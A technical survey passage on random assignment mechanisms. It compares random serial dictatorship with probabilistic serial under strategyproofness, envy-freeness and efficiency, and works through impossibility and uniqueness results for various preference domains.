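A mechanism that is both strategyproof and envy-free cannot be ex post efficient. *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2023) proves that, with three or more agents, such a mechanism cannot even be unanimous. A mechanism is unanimous if it gives every agent their favourite whenever all the favourites are different. Ex post efficiency implies unanimity, because this is the only efficient assignment when the favourites are different. Shende and Purohit (2023) found the same result independently in *Strategy-proof and envy-free mechanisms for house allocation*.

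Suppose a mechanism for three agents has all three properties. If one agent's favourite object is the last choice of the other two, that agent must get it for certain. When the other two have different favourites, this follows from unanimity. If one of those two then swaps its top two objects, both have the same ranking. Strategyproofness keeps the swapping agent's chance of getting its last choice at zero, and envy-freeness then requires the same for the other.

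Now let agent 1 rank b, c, a and let agents 2 and 3 rank a, b, c.

1. To find agent 2's and agent 3's chances of b, first suppose that agent 1 ranks b, a, c and the others rank a, c, b. Agent 1 gets b for certain, and the others get half of a each. When they move b up to second place, they keep these halves. Everyone now ranks c last and so gets 1/3 of it, which leaves agents 2 and 3 with 1/6 of b each. Agent 1's order of a and c does not affect its chance of b, so the others also get 1/6 of b each at the original profile.
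2. To find their chances of c, suppose that agent 1 ranks c, b, a and the others rank b, a, c. Agent 1 gets c for certain, and the others again get half of a each. When agent 1 moves b to the top, it still gets no a. Everyone now ranks b first and so gets 1/3 of it, which leaves agents 2 and 3 with 1/6 of c each. They keep this when they swap a and b.

At the original profile, agents 2 and 3 must therefore each get object a with probability 1 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. These probabilities sum to 4/3, which is impossible because there is only one copy of a.

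Basteck and Ehlers show that if a strategyproof and envy-free mechanism always gives every agent an object, it can guarantee n agents whose favourites all differ at most a 2/n chance each of getting their favourite. For example, ten students who each want a different room could all have their favourite, but such a mechanism can guarantee each of them at most a one-in-five chance of getting it.

Leaving some objects unassigned relaxes this limit. With three agents, a mechanism can then raise the guarantee from 2/3 to 17/18, but each agent goes without an object with probability 1/18, whatever the reports. No mechanism can do better if it must also give the same guarantee to any agent whose favourite everyone else ranks last. Adding agents can never raise the best possible guarantee for agents with different favourites.

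### Random dictatorship with equal division

Basteck and Ehlers also constructed a mechanism that reaches the 2/n limit and gives every agent an object. It draws one agent at random, gives that agent its favourite object and distributes the remaining objects among the others with equal chances, ignoring their rankings. If nobody else ranks an agent's favourite first, the agent has a 1/n chance of being drawn and getting it, plus a 1/n chance of getting it after someone else is drawn, for a total of 2/n.

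An agent's report affects its own lottery only when the mechanism draws that agent, and the agent then does best by naming its true favourite. There is also no envy between any two agents i and j. When the mechanism draws a third agent, i and j have the same chance of getting each object. If their favourites differ, then when the mechanism draws i or j, agent i is more likely overall than j to get i's favourite and less likely to get j's, and their chances of getting every other object are equal. If they have the same favourite, their lotteries are identical.

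In the three-agent profile from the first section, agent 1 ranks a, b, c; agent 2 ranks b, a, c; and agent 3 ranks b, c, a. If the mechanism draws agent 1, that agent gets a, and a coin toss assigns b and c to the other two. If it draws agent 2 or agent 3, that agent gets b, and a coin toss assigns a and c to the other two.

| | RSD: a | RSD: b | RSD: c | New mechanism: a | New mechanism: b | New mechanism: c |
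|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The new mechanism lowers agent 1's chance of a or b from 5/6 to 2/3, the chance agent 2 already had. This removes agent 2's envy of agent 1 but doesn't make agent 2 better off. Agent 3 now has a 1/6 chance of a, its worst object, and agent 1 has a larger chance of c than before, so the two would like to trade.

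With three agents, this table of probabilities is the only one possible for a mechanism that is strategyproof and envy-free, always gives everyone an object, and never draws an assignment that could be changed to make all three agents better off. But RSD dominates the new mechanism at every profile, and Basteck and Ehlers themselves call it "a rather unsatisfactory solution". A manager who switches from RSD to the new mechanism removes the envy but gives no agent a better lottery.

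## Partly shared rankings: where possibility ends

In this section, a mechanism is suitable if it is strategyproof and ordinally efficient and treats equals equally. With four or more agents, PS is suitable if everyone has the same strict ranking, but no mechanism is suitable if agents may have any strict ranking. Most real cases lie in between, because people agree about some objects and not about others. This section covers how much agents can disagree before no suitable mechanism exists. It assumes that there are at least four agents and as many objects as agents, and that rankings have no ties unless stated otherwise.

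### Two flats on every floor

*On Random Assignment Problems* (Liu, 2017) gives the example of a skyscraper with two flats on each floor. Everyone prefers a higher floor to a lower one, but people may disagree about the two flats on the same floor. Each floor is a tier, meaning a group of objects, and all agents rank the tiers in the same order. In a restricted tier domain, each tier has one or two objects, and agents may order the objects within a tier as they like.

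Under PS, all n agents start on the top tier, finish it at the same moment and move down together. Each agent therefore gets a total probability of 2/n from every tier of two objects, whatever they report.

In the profile where RSD missed a trade, the tiers are {a, b} above {c, d}, agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank b, a, d, c. PS gives agent 1 a 1/2 chance of a and a 1/2 chance of c. If agent 1 claims to prefer b to a, three agents eat b and finish it at time 1/3. By then agent 2 has eaten a third of a, and the four agents split the rest, taking 1/6 each. Agent 1 now has a 1/6 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of b. These still total 1/2, and the chances of c and d are the same as before, so the lie only replaces a 1/3 chance of a with a 1/3 chance of b, which agent 1 likes less.

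No lie within a tier can do the opposite. If at most half the agents prefer a to b, each agent who does gets a with probability 2/n, the most anyone can get from the tier. If more than half prefer a, those agents share a equally, and one of them who pretends to prefer b gets only what is left of a after b has run out.

*Random assignments on preference domains with a tier structure* (Liu and Zeng, 2019) proves that PS is the only suitable mechanism on such a domain, and also the only one that is ordinally efficient and envy-free. The first result can be proved as follows. Every report has the same tiers in the same order, so by strategyproofness an agent who changes their report keeps the same total from each tier. If all agents report the same ranking R, each gets a total of 2/n from every two-object tier. If some agents report other rankings, each of them would keep their total by switching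 to R, which would leave one fewer agent reporting a different ranking. By induction that total is 2/n, and the agents who report R share the rest equally, so they also get 2/n. Efficiency then requires that the agents who prefer a get as much of it as their totals allow, and a similar induction shows that they share it equally.

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and efficiency of the random serial dictatorship on preference domains*, found that RSD is envy-free on these domains too. RSD is ordinally efficient only under a further condition, which the four-agent profile above must violate. As with deadlines, RSD is worse than PS only in efficiency.

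Liu extends the uniqueness result to agents who may refuse objects, as long as each agent accepts or refuses whole tiers. Suppose a service has one morning and one afternoon slot each day, and each day is a tier. Everyone prefers an earlier day, but people disagree about the time of day, and each person has a last day they would accept, which only they know. PS is still the only suitable mechanism. With a single slot each day, this is the deadline domain of Bogomolnaia and Moulin.

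### One object in three neighbouring places

Tiers of two let an object take two neighbouring places in the ranking. Allowing a third place is enough for impossibility, even if nothing else about the ranking varies. Kasajima (2012), in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible goods with single-peaked preferences*, proves this for four agents using only the rankings abcd, bacd and bcad, where agents agree on the order of b, c and d and only the position of a changes.

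The proof uses the same two rules, about swaps and trades, as the eight-profile proof for all strict rankings. When all four reports are the same, each agent gets 1/4 of each object. The table shows what the three properties then require at other profiles. As before, "1/3 a" means a 1/3 chance of a, and the table omits chances of zero.

| Profile | Reports | abcd, each | bacd, each | bcad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
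| 1 | three abcd, one bacd | 1/3 a, 1/6 b, 1/4 c, 1/4 d | 1/2 b, 1/4 c, 1/4 d | – |
| 2 | two abcd, two bacd | 1/2 a, 1/4 c, 1/4 d | 1/2 b, 1/4 c, 1/4 d | – |
| 3 | one abcd, three bacd | 1/2 a, 1/4 c, 1/4 d | 1/6 a, 1/3 b, 1/4 c, 1/4 d | – |
| 4 | three bacd, one bcad | – | 1/3 a, 1/4 b, 1/6 c, 1/4 d | 1/4 b, 1/2 c, 1/4 d |
| 5 | one abcd, two bacd, one bcad | 7/12 a, 1/6 c, 1/4 d | 5/24 a, 1/3 b, 5/24 c, 1/4 d | 1/3 b, 5/12 c, 1/4 d |
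| 6 | three abcd, one bcad | 1/3 a, 1/6 b, 1/4 c, 1/4 d | – | 1/2 b, 1/4 c, 1/4 d |

In profile 5, for example, the agent who reports abcd keeps 1/6 of c and 1/4 of d from profile 4, and efficiency requires the remaining 7/12 to be a. The agent who reports bcad keeps 1/3 of b and 1/4 of d from profile 3 and gets 5/12 of c. The other two agents split what remains.

Now let two agents report abcd, one bacd and one bcad. Four comparisons determine how much of c each agent gets:

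- One of the agents reporting abcd could have switched from bacd in profile 5, so that agent has 5/24 of c.
- By equal treatment, the other agent reporting abcd also has 5/24.
- The agent reporting bacd could have switched from abcd in profile 6 and so has 1/4.
- The agent reporting bcad keeps 1/2 of b and 1/4 of d from profile 2, holds no a, and so has 1/4 of c.

These shares add up to 11/12, which leaves 1/12 of c unassigned. But each agent must receive a full object, so no suitable mechanism exists.

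If the manager requires envy-freeness instead of equal treatment, the contradiction arises sooner, in profile 5. The two agents who report bacd each have a 13/24 chance of getting a or b, their two best objects. The agent who reports abcd has a 14/24 chance, so both of them envy that agent.

### Single-peaked rankings

Kasajima's three rankings are single-peaked along the line a, b, c, d, like the four that Chun and Yun used. One of Kasajima's examples is a row of parking spaces, where each driver wants to be close to the building they visit most. Kasajima proves that with four or more agents, no suitable mechanism exists for single-peaked rankings, even though single-peakedness avoids impossibilities in many other problems. The result also holds when the numbers of agents and objects differ. With three agents, RSD is suitable for all strict rankings, including single-peaked ones.

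Ties make the problem worse here too. Kasajima showed that if agents can also be indifferent between objects on opposite sides of their favourite, no mechanism for four or more agents is ordinally efficient, envy-free and even weakly strategyproof. Suppose agents 2 and 3 rank b, c, a, d, agent 4 ranks b, c, d, a, and agent 1 ranks b first, a and c tied for second, and d last. Efficiency and envy-freeness give agent 1 a 29/36 chance of avoiding d. By pretending to prefer c to a, agent 1 raises this to 30/36 and keeps the same 1/4 chance of b.

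Requiring all agents to have the same favourite helps only if that favourite is at one end of the line, as Chang and Chun (2016) showed in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible objects when agents have single-peaked preferences*. Everyone then has the same ranking, and equal division is suitable. If the common favourite is anywhere else, no suitable mechanism exists for four or more agents. With the line a, b, c, d and the common favourite b, the only admissible rankings are bacd, bcad and bcda, and these three are enough for the impossibility.

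Chang and Chun (2017), in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible objects when agents have the same preferences*, show that the three properties are incompatible even if all agents have the same ranking except for the position of one object. They state this result without reference to single-peakedness. Their proof holds for four or more agents and uses three rankings that differ only in whether one object comes last, second to last or third to last.

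### Domains connected by swaps of neighbours

Liu and Zeng's main theorem, which covers all these failures, is that a connected domain has a suitable mechanism only if it is a restricted tier domain. Two rankings are adjacent if they differ only in the order of two neighbouring objects. A domain is connected if one can get from any admissible ranking to any other through a sequence of admissible rankings, each adjacent to the one before. The strict domain, the single-peaked domain and the tier domains are all connected. Liu and Zeng later stated the theorem for what they call weakly connected domains.

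The proof begins with a more general version of the moving-object result. No suitable mechanism exists if one object can take three neighbouring places while the two objects it passes keep their order. All three rankings must have the same set of objects above these places and the same set below, but agents may order the objects within each set in any way.

Suppose agents may disagree about two neighbouring objects, a and b. In a connected domain, any ranking that puts a or b elsewhere must be reachable by swaps of neighbours. Liu and Zeng show that any such sequence of swaps would give some object three neighbouring places across the admissible rankings. If a suitable mechanism exists, a and b must therefore occupy the same two places in every admissible ranking. The same is true of every other pair that agents may order differently, so the objects fall into tiers of one or two.

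The theorem allows only small domains. With ten objects, a restricted tier domain contains at most 32 of the roughly 3.6 million possible rankings. The allowed domains are exactly the same whether the fairness condition is envy-freeness or the weaker condition of equal treatment.

### Domains connected by swaps of whole groups

A domain that is not connected can allow much more disagreement. Liu (2016), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Probabilistic Serial Rule on Sequentially Dichotomous Domains*, constructs such a domain from a series of questions. The manager divides the objects into two groups and asks each agent which group they want. Agents must prefer every object in the chosen group to every object in the other. The manager then divides one of the groups and asks again, until every group is a single object. A sequentially dichotomous domain consists of all the rankings that agents can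 express by answering one such series of questions.

*Random Assignments On Sequentially Dichotomous Domains* illustrates this with four cars. The first question separates a and b, which have automatic transmissions, from c and d, which have manual ones. The second separates a from b by whether the car is an SUV, and the third separates c from d by whether the price is above $20,000. The eight possible sets of answers give the rankings abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, cdab, cdba, dcab and dcba. In general, n objects require n − 1 questions, which allow 2^(n−1) rankings, as many as in the single-peaked domain. Every object is the favourite in some ranking, and the reverse of each admissible ranking is also admissible.

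The domain is not connected because swapping two neighbours in any of the first four rankings never produces one of the last four. It consists of two tier domains, one with {a, b} on top and one with {c, d} on top. If a domain has a suitable mechanism, each of its connected pieces must be a tier domain, because the mechanism remains suitable on each piece.

PS is strategyproof on every sequentially dichotomous domain because any lie amounts to a series of swaps between neighbouring groups, beginning with the largest groups. No agent ranks another object between those of the two groups being swapped, so an agent who starts eating from either group continues until both have run out. The order in which agents eat these objects does not affect when both groups run out, so nothing outside the two groups changes. Within them, the liar's chance of getting each object in the group it moved down never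 rises, and its chance of getting each object in the other group never falls. Each swap can therefore only move probability from objects the agent truly likes more to objects it likes less.

For example, let agent 1 rank the cars a, b, c, d and the other three agents rank them c, d, a, b. PS gives agent 1 the lottery (3/4, 1/4, 0, 0). If agent 1 swaps the two pairs and reports c, d, a, b, all the reports are the same and it gets each car with probability 1/4. If it also swaps c and d, reporting d, c, a, b, it gets (1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2).

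At the same profile, the PS assignment is one of many that are efficient and envy-free. Agent 1 could get a with any probability x from 1/4 to 3/4 and b with probability 1 − x, while the other three agents split the rest of each object equally. Of these assignments, PS gives the one that is best for agent 1. It is still open which rules are efficient and envy-free on the whole domain, and which properties would single out PS.

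### In what sense these domains are maximal

A sequentially dichotomous domain is maximal for PS, meaning that PS stops being strategyproof if any other ranking is added to the domain. Suppose, for example, that acbd is added to the car example, and that agent 1 ranks the objects acbd, agent 2 ranks them abcd, and agents 3 and 4 rank them bacd. PS gives agent 4 a 1/2 chance of b and no chance of a. If agent 4 instead reports abcd, three agents finish a at time 1/3. Agent 1 then turns to c, and the other three share what remains of b. Agent 4 now has a 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 chance of getting a or b. Its chance of b alone falls to 2/9, so agent 4 gains from the lie only if it likes a nearly as much as b.

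The theorem concerns only PS, so another mechanism could still be suitable on a larger domain. In the car example no such mechanism exists, because b can take three neighbouring places in acbd, abcd and bacd. "Maximal" also does not mean that every domain on which PS is strategyproof lies inside a sequentially dichotomous one. For example, PS is strategyproof if the only admissible rankings are abcd and cadb, but no first question fits both, since no division into two groups keeps each group together in both rankings.

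A manager may be able to influence the domain by deciding how to describe the objects. Liu mentions Singapore's Housing Development Board, which lists flats by number of rooms, then floor area, then numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Suppose applicants compare flats by the first attribute, use the second only to break ties, and so on. Liu shows that PS is then strategyproof if each attribute divides the flats still tied into at most two groups. If an attribute divides them into three, applicants may rank these groups in any order, and one group can take three neighbouring places just as a single object can. For groups of several objects, the impossibility relies on two numerical assumptions that Liu checked by computer for up to 1,000 objects but did not prove. This approach also depends on applicants following the list. Someone who would accept fewer rooms for a much larger floor area may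 have a ranking that no set of answers about the attributes can express.

### From full agreement to none

One way to measure agreement is to count the pairs of objects that no two agents who accept both objects may rank in opposite orders. Four objects form six pairs.

| Domain with four objects | Pairs without conflict | Rankings | Suitable mechanisms, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict ranking | 6 | 1 | equal division |
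| One ranking, private deadlines | 6 | 5 | PS only |
| One ranking, private start dates | 6 | 4 | several, including PS and RSD |
| One ranking, with ties | 6 | 8 | none |
| Tiers {a, b} above {c, d} | 4 | 4 | PS only |
| Single-peaked, common favourite b | 4 | 3 | none |
| One object in any place | 3 | 4 | none |
| Sequentially dichotomous | 0 | 8 | PS, possibly others |
| Single-peaked | 0 | 8 | none |
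| All strict rankings | 0 | 24 | none |

No single point on this scale separates possible from impossible. The tier domain and the domain with common favourite b each leave two pairs of objects open to disagreement. In the tier domain, agents may disagree about a and b and about c and d, two pairs with no object in common. With the common favourite, they may disagree about a and c and about a and d, so both pairs include a.

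The sequentially dichotomous and single-peaked domains are even harder to tell apart by how much agents agree. Each has eight rankings and allows completely opposite tastes. On both, majority votes between pairs of objects never form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, which is a standard sign of orderly disagreement in voting theory. Yet PS is suitable on the sequentially dichotomous domain, while no mechanism is suitable on the single-peaked one. PS can be suitable even when an object moves from first place to last between rankings. For example, it is suitable if the only admissible rankings are abcd and bcda, because a manager can first ask whether agents prefer a to the group {b, c, d}. The impossibility arises when the domain also includes rankings that place a second and third.

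With private deadlines, "nothing" can take any of five places in the ranking, and PS is still suitable. Unlike a scarce object, "nothing" is available to everyone at once, so giving one agent a higher chance of it does not lower anyone else's. If agents share a ranking with ties, however, no mechanism is suitable. These agents never want opposite things, but they have a reason to hide their indifference.

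## Any strict ranking: is random serial dictatorship the only one left?

When agents may have any strict ranking, a manager who wants strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals has to settle for ex post efficiency. RSD has these three properties, but for more than twenty years economists did not know whether any other mechanism did. RSD is the only one in markets with the fewest agents and objects, but almost all larger markets allow others.

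In this section, a mechanism qualifies if it is strategyproof, is ex post efficient, and treats equals equally. The number of objects may differ from the number of agents, but everyone prefers any object to nothing. Two mechanisms count as the same if, at every profile, they give each agent the same probability of getting each object.

### Three agents

In 2001, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that RSD is the only qualifying mechanism for three agents and three objects. The profile from the first section shows how the properties determine the assignment. Agent 1 ranks a, b, c; agent 2 ranks b, a, c; and agent 3 ranks b, c, a.

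1. Efficiency means that agent 1 never gets b, because whoever had a would want to swap. Likewise, agent 3 never gets a.
2. Agents 2 and 3 therefore share b. If agent 3 swapped a and c in its report, it would have the same ranking as agent 2, and each would get half of b. By strategyproofness, a swap lower down leaves agent 3's chance of b unchanged, so each gets half of b at the original profile too. Agent 3's lottery over a, b and c is (0, 1/2, 1/2).
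3. To find agent 2's chance of c, let agent 2 report a, b, c, which leaves that chance unchanged. If agent 3 also reported a, b, c, everyone would get 1/3 of each object. When agent 3 moves b to the top, it keeps 1/3 of c and efficiency rules out a, so it gets 2/3 of b. It keeps this 2/3 when it then moves c above a, and it still gets no a. Agents 1 and 2 share the remaining 2/3 of c equally.
4. At the original profile, agent 2 therefore has 1/3 of c and 1/2 of b, which leaves 1/6 for a. Agent 1 gets the other 5/6 of a and 1/6 of c.

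These are exactly the RSD probabilities. According to *Fairness and Efficiency*, the theorem for three agents still holds if equal treatment is weakened to require only that no agent's lottery is strictly dominated by the lottery of another agent with the same ranking.

### From four agents to the full classification

For years, no one could prove the uniqueness result by hand for four agents and four objects. Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, list three groups of researchers who extended the result to this case, two of them in private communications.

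Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023), one of the three, turned the question into linear algebra in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*. They treated every probability at every profile as an unknown and weakened efficiency and strategyproofness slightly, so that all the requirements became linear equations. If the equations have only one solution, RSD is the only qualifying mechanism. There are n² · (n!)ⁿ unknowns before using any symmetry, which is about 5.3 million for four agents and 622 billion for five. Earlier versions of the paper reported a computer proof of uniqueness for up to five agents, but Brandt and colleagues withdrew this claim because they doubted the program was correct.

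Basteck and Ehlers disproved the claim for five agents by constructing qualifying mechanisms other than RSD for all markets with at least five agents and five objects. Ben Zaquen and Holzman then settled all remaining cases and proved the four-agent result without a computer.

| Agents | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 or more objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | RSD only | RSD only | RSD only | RSD only |
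| 3 | RSD only | RSD only | RSD only | RSD only |
| 4 | others too | others too | RSD only | others too |
| 5 or more | others too | others too | others too | others too |

The rule about domains in the first section partly explains the odd-looking row for four agents. Assigning three objects to four agents is equivalent to assigning four objects when all four agents rank the same object last, because getting nothing acts as the fourth object. This domain is smaller than the domain of all strict rankings of four objects, so strategyproofness rules out fewer lies and other mechanisms may qualify.

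The proof for four agents and four objects starts from profiles where everyone agrees and works towards more disagreement. Suppose agent i ranks x just above y, and at most one other agent prefers x to y. If i swaps the two, the agents disagree less, so by induction the table for the new profile is already known. The swap does not affect i's chances of the other two objects, so i's chances of them in the original profile are also known. A second pair of this kind, or an object that i cannot efficiently receive, then determines the rest of i's lottery. Ben Zaquen and Holzman checked the remaining profiles one by one.

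### All qualifying mechanisms for two objects

With two objects, a and b, a single function describes every qualifying mechanism. Each of the n agents gets one of the objects with probability 2/n, whatever the reports. Equal treatment requires this when all agents report the same ranking. If an agent then swaps a and b, that agent's chance of getting nothing stays the same, and the other profiles follow by induction.

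Let R be the set of agents who prefer a. They all have the same ranking, so they all get a with the same probability, φ(R). This number determines the whole table. Each agent in R gets b with probability 2/n − φ(R), and the other agents share what is left equally. The possible values are

1/n ≤ φ(R) ≤ min{2/n, 1/|R|},

where |R| is the number of agents in R. The upper limit holds because nobody's total exceeds 2/n and there is only one unit of a. The lower limit comes from efficiency. An agent who prefers a can get b only if another agent who prefers a already has a. The agents in R are therefore at least as likely to receive a as b in total, which means that φ(R) ≥ 2/n − φ(R).

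Efficiency also fixes the value for some sets. If only one agent prefers a, that agent never gets b, so φ(R) = 2/n. If only one agent prefers b, that agent never gets a, so φ(R) = 1/(n − 1).

Strategyproofness adds no further condition. An agent who reports a as its favourite gets a with probability at least 1/n. The agents in R together get at least |R|/n of a, so an agent who reports b as its favourite gets a with probability at most 1/n. Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that every function within these limits gives a qualifying mechanism.

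With two or three agents, these conditions determine φ. With four agents, φ can take any value from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of the six possible pairs of agents who prefer a. Suppose agents 1 and 2 prefer a, and agents 3 and 4 prefer b. If φ is the same for all pairs, each agent's chances are as follows.

| Mechanism | Favourite | Other object | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
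| RSD (φ = 5/12) | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| φ = 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The manager carries out the last mechanism at this profile by drawing one of the two agents who want a and one of the two who want b. Every agent does better than under RSD. RSD wastes some probability because the first two agents may both want the same object, in which case the second has to take the other one.

### Altering a mechanism and averaging again

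For larger markets, the proofs start with a strategyproof, efficient mechanism that becomes RSD when averaged over all relabellings of the agents, such as a serial dictatorship in a fixed order or RSD itself. The next step is to alter this mechanism at a few profiles while keeping it strategyproof and efficient. Averaging the altered mechanism over all relabellings then ensures equal treatment. If the alterations don't cancel out in the average, the result is a qualifying mechanism other than RSD.

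Ben Zaquen and Holzman obtained an example with four agents and five objects by removing one agent from Basteck and Ehlers's five-agent mechanism. Let the agents rank the objects as follows, where the order of the last two objects does not matter for agents 2 to 4:

- agent 1: a, b, c, d, e
- agent 2: e, a, c, …
- agent 3: e, b, c, …
- agent 4: e, d, c, …

RSD gives agent 1 object a with probability 3/4, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/12. Agent 1 gets c only if it comes last and agent 4 comes first. In some other orders nobody takes b. The alteration lowers the probabilities of two assignments by a small ε each and raises those of two others by the same amount.

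| Change | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | An order that gives this assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ε | c | a | b | e | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| −ε | a | c | e | d | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| +ε | b | a | e | d | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| +ε | a | c | b | e | 4, 1, 2, 3 |

All four assignments are Pareto efficient because each results from agents picking objects in some order. Agents 2, 3 and 4 have the same chances of each object as before. Agent 1's chance of getting b rises by ε, and its chance of getting c falls by ε.

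The mechanism makes this kind of change whenever agents 2 to 4 report the three favourites listed above and agent 1 ranks a and b above c and d. It moves ε from whichever of c and d agent 1 prefers to whichever of a and b it likes less. Agents 2 to 4 can switch this change on or off, but doing so never affects their own lotteries.

Agent 1 might try to influence the alteration in three ways:

- If it reports c above b, it loses an alteration that helps it.
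- If it swaps a and b, the extra ε goes to a instead of b. But its chance of a under RSD falls from 3/4 to 1/6.
- If it swaps c and d, it gives up ε of d instead of ε of c. But the 1/12 chance of c that it has under RSD becomes a 1/12 chance of d.

In the last two cases, the loss under RSD outweighs the gain if ε is below 1/24.

Only one of the 24 relabellings triggers the alteration at this profile, so averaging divides its effect by 24. With ε = 1/48, agent 1's chance of b is 1/1152 higher than under RSD. The averaged mechanism makes nobody worse off at any profile, so it narrowly dominates RSD.

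The five-agent mechanism does not have this advantage. With five agents and five objects, every object has to go to someone, so agent 5 gives up ε of b and receives ε of c, which leaves it worse off if it prefers b to c.

### Requirements that do not restore uniqueness

Basteck and Ehlers's mechanism is also anonymous and neutral, meaning that relabelling the agents or the objects only relabels the outcome, so adding these two requirements does not single out RSD. Basteck and Ehlers asked whether adding a further condition, bounded invariance, would.

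A mechanism is boundedly invariant if an agent cannot change anyone's chance of getting an object x by changing its ranking only below x. Upper invariance, which is part of strategyproofness, requires this only for the agent's own chance. RSD is boundedly invariant because, in any given order, such a change affects the agent's pick only if x and everything it ranks above x are already gone. PS is boundedly invariant for the same reason that it is upper invariant. Heo shows in *Probabilistic assignment of objects* that PS is the only mechanism that is ordinally efficient, envy-free and boundedly invariant.

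The four-agent mechanism described above violates the condition. Suppose agent 1 prefers b to a, so the alteration gives it extra probability of a. If agent 2 moves c from third place to fourth, it changes only the part of its ranking below a, but the alteration no longer applies and agent 1 loses the extra probability of a.

Ben Zaquen and Holzman showed that the answer is no by constructing a different alteration. With six objects, a, b, h1, h2, h3 and h4, it applies when agents 1 to 4 all rank a first and b second, and each ranks a different one of the other four third. If agent 5 ranks these four in the order h1, h2, h3, h4, the alteration moves probability ε from h3 to h2 in agent 5's lottery. A sixth agent, if there is one, gets the opposite change. Agents 1 to 4 can influence the alteration only by changing their top three objects. Only a and b can be ranked above such a change, and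 the alteration never affects anyone's chance of either. Agent 5 can influence it only by reordering h1 to h4. Swapping two neighbours among these four changes the alteration's effect only on the two swapped objects, so agent 5's chances of objects ranked above them stay the same.

The table below lists the requirements that Ben Zaquen and Holzman added to strategyproofness and ex post efficiency without restoring uniqueness. It uses n for the number of agents and m for the number of objects.

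| Added requirements | Other mechanisms exist if |
|---|---|
| anonymity, neutrality, bounded invariance and non-bossiness | n ≥ m − 1 ≥ 5 |
| the same, and cross monotonicity | n ≥ m − 1 ≥ 7 |

Non-bossiness, as before, means that an agent cannot change other agents' lotteries without changing its own. Cross monotonicity means that if an agent moves an object up in its ranking, no other agent's chance of getting that object increases.

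### Can another mechanism dominate RSD?

Other mechanisms matter little to a manager unless one of them is better than RSD. Basteck and Ehlers proved that when there are as many objects as agents and each agent receives one, no strategyproof and boundedly invariant mechanism dominates RSD. More generally, no such mechanism dominates another that is also ex post efficient.

The relative numbers of agents and objects matter here. With two objects and four agents, bounded invariance imposes no restriction, because any change of report changes the agent's favourite. The mechanism with φ = 1/2 therefore satisfies it and still dominates RSD. With five agents and six objects, there is no sixth agent to be made worse off by the change in the previous example, so agent 5 gains and nobody loses.

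Ben Zaquen and Holzman find that without bounded invariance, some qualifying mechanism dominates RSD whenever there are at least two more agents than objects, or at least four agents and more objects than agents. They extend their small examples to these markets by adding agents who pick first. If those agents leave exactly the objects in the small example, the remaining agents use the better mechanism. Otherwise, the remaining agents use RSD.

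They leave two cases open: markets with five or more agents and equally many objects, and markets with four or more agents and exactly one fewer object than agents. In a balanced market, Basteck and Ehlers's theorem implies that any qualifying mechanism that dominates RSD must violate bounded invariance. An agent could then sometimes change another agent's chance of getting an object by reordering only the objects it ranks below that one.

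### Obvious strategyproofness

Strengthening the three properties too far rules out every mechanism, as the previous sections showed for ordinal efficiency and envy-freeness. But even if the original three do not single out RSD, they do when strategyproofness is strengthened in either of two ways.

The first concerns how agents take part in the mechanism. A strategyproof mechanism may still be hard to trust, because an agent has to reason about what the others might do to see that honesty is best. A mechanism run as a sequential game is obviously strategyproof if, whenever an agent moves, the worst outcome they can get from honest play is at least as good as the best they can get from deviating.

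RSD meets this condition if agents take turns picking in person. Each agent gets the object it picks, so picking the best one left is obviously right. If agents submit their rankings in advance, RSD is still strategyproof but no longer obviously so. An agent may get its last choice with an honest ranking if it comes late in the order, and its favourite with a false ranking if it comes early.

Pycia and Troyan (*Econometrica*, 2026) proved that with as many objects as agents, RSD is the only mechanism that is obviously strategyproof, Pareto efficient and symmetric. Symmetry here means anonymity, which is stronger than equal treatment. Any mechanism with these properties gives every complete assignment the same probability as RSD does, and so produces the same table. So no obviously strategyproof game can implement Basteck and Ehlers's mechanism, which is symmetric and efficient but differs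 from RSD.

The theorem covers games that look quite unlike RSD. In one of Pycia and Troyan's examples, an agent may take an object or pass and wait for something better. With the objects renamed to fit the profile used above, the rules are as follows:

1. The first player may take a or c, or pass. If they take one, the second player picks from the other two objects and the third gets what is left.
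2. If the first player passes, the second may take c or pass. If they take c, the first gets b and the third gets a.
3. If both pass, the third player may take any object. If they take b, the first picks between a and c and the second gets the other. If they take a or c, the first gets b and the second gets the remaining object.

A first player who likes b best can safely pass, because they will either get b or still be able to choose between a and c. But the game gives some players an advantage over others, so Pycia and Troyan assign the roles at random. In this example, agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. The outcomes below list the objects that agents 1, 2 and 3 get, in that order.

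| Order of agents | Outcome under RSD | Outcome in the passing game |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 1, 3, 2 | a, c, b | a, c, b |
| 2, 1, 3 | a, b, c | c, a, b |
| 2, 3, 1 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 3, 1, 2 | a, c, b | a, b, c |
| 3, 2, 1 | c, a, b | a, c, b |

The same order can lead to different outcomes, but each assignment occurs equally often in both columns. Pycia and Troyan's proof generalizes this. They show that it is enough to consider deterministic games with randomly assigned roles, then match each way of assigning the roles with its own order of picking that leads to the same assignment. The matching may depend on the agents' rankings, but since all role assignments and all orders are equally likely, each assignment has the same probability under both mechanisms.

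### Probabilistic monotonicity

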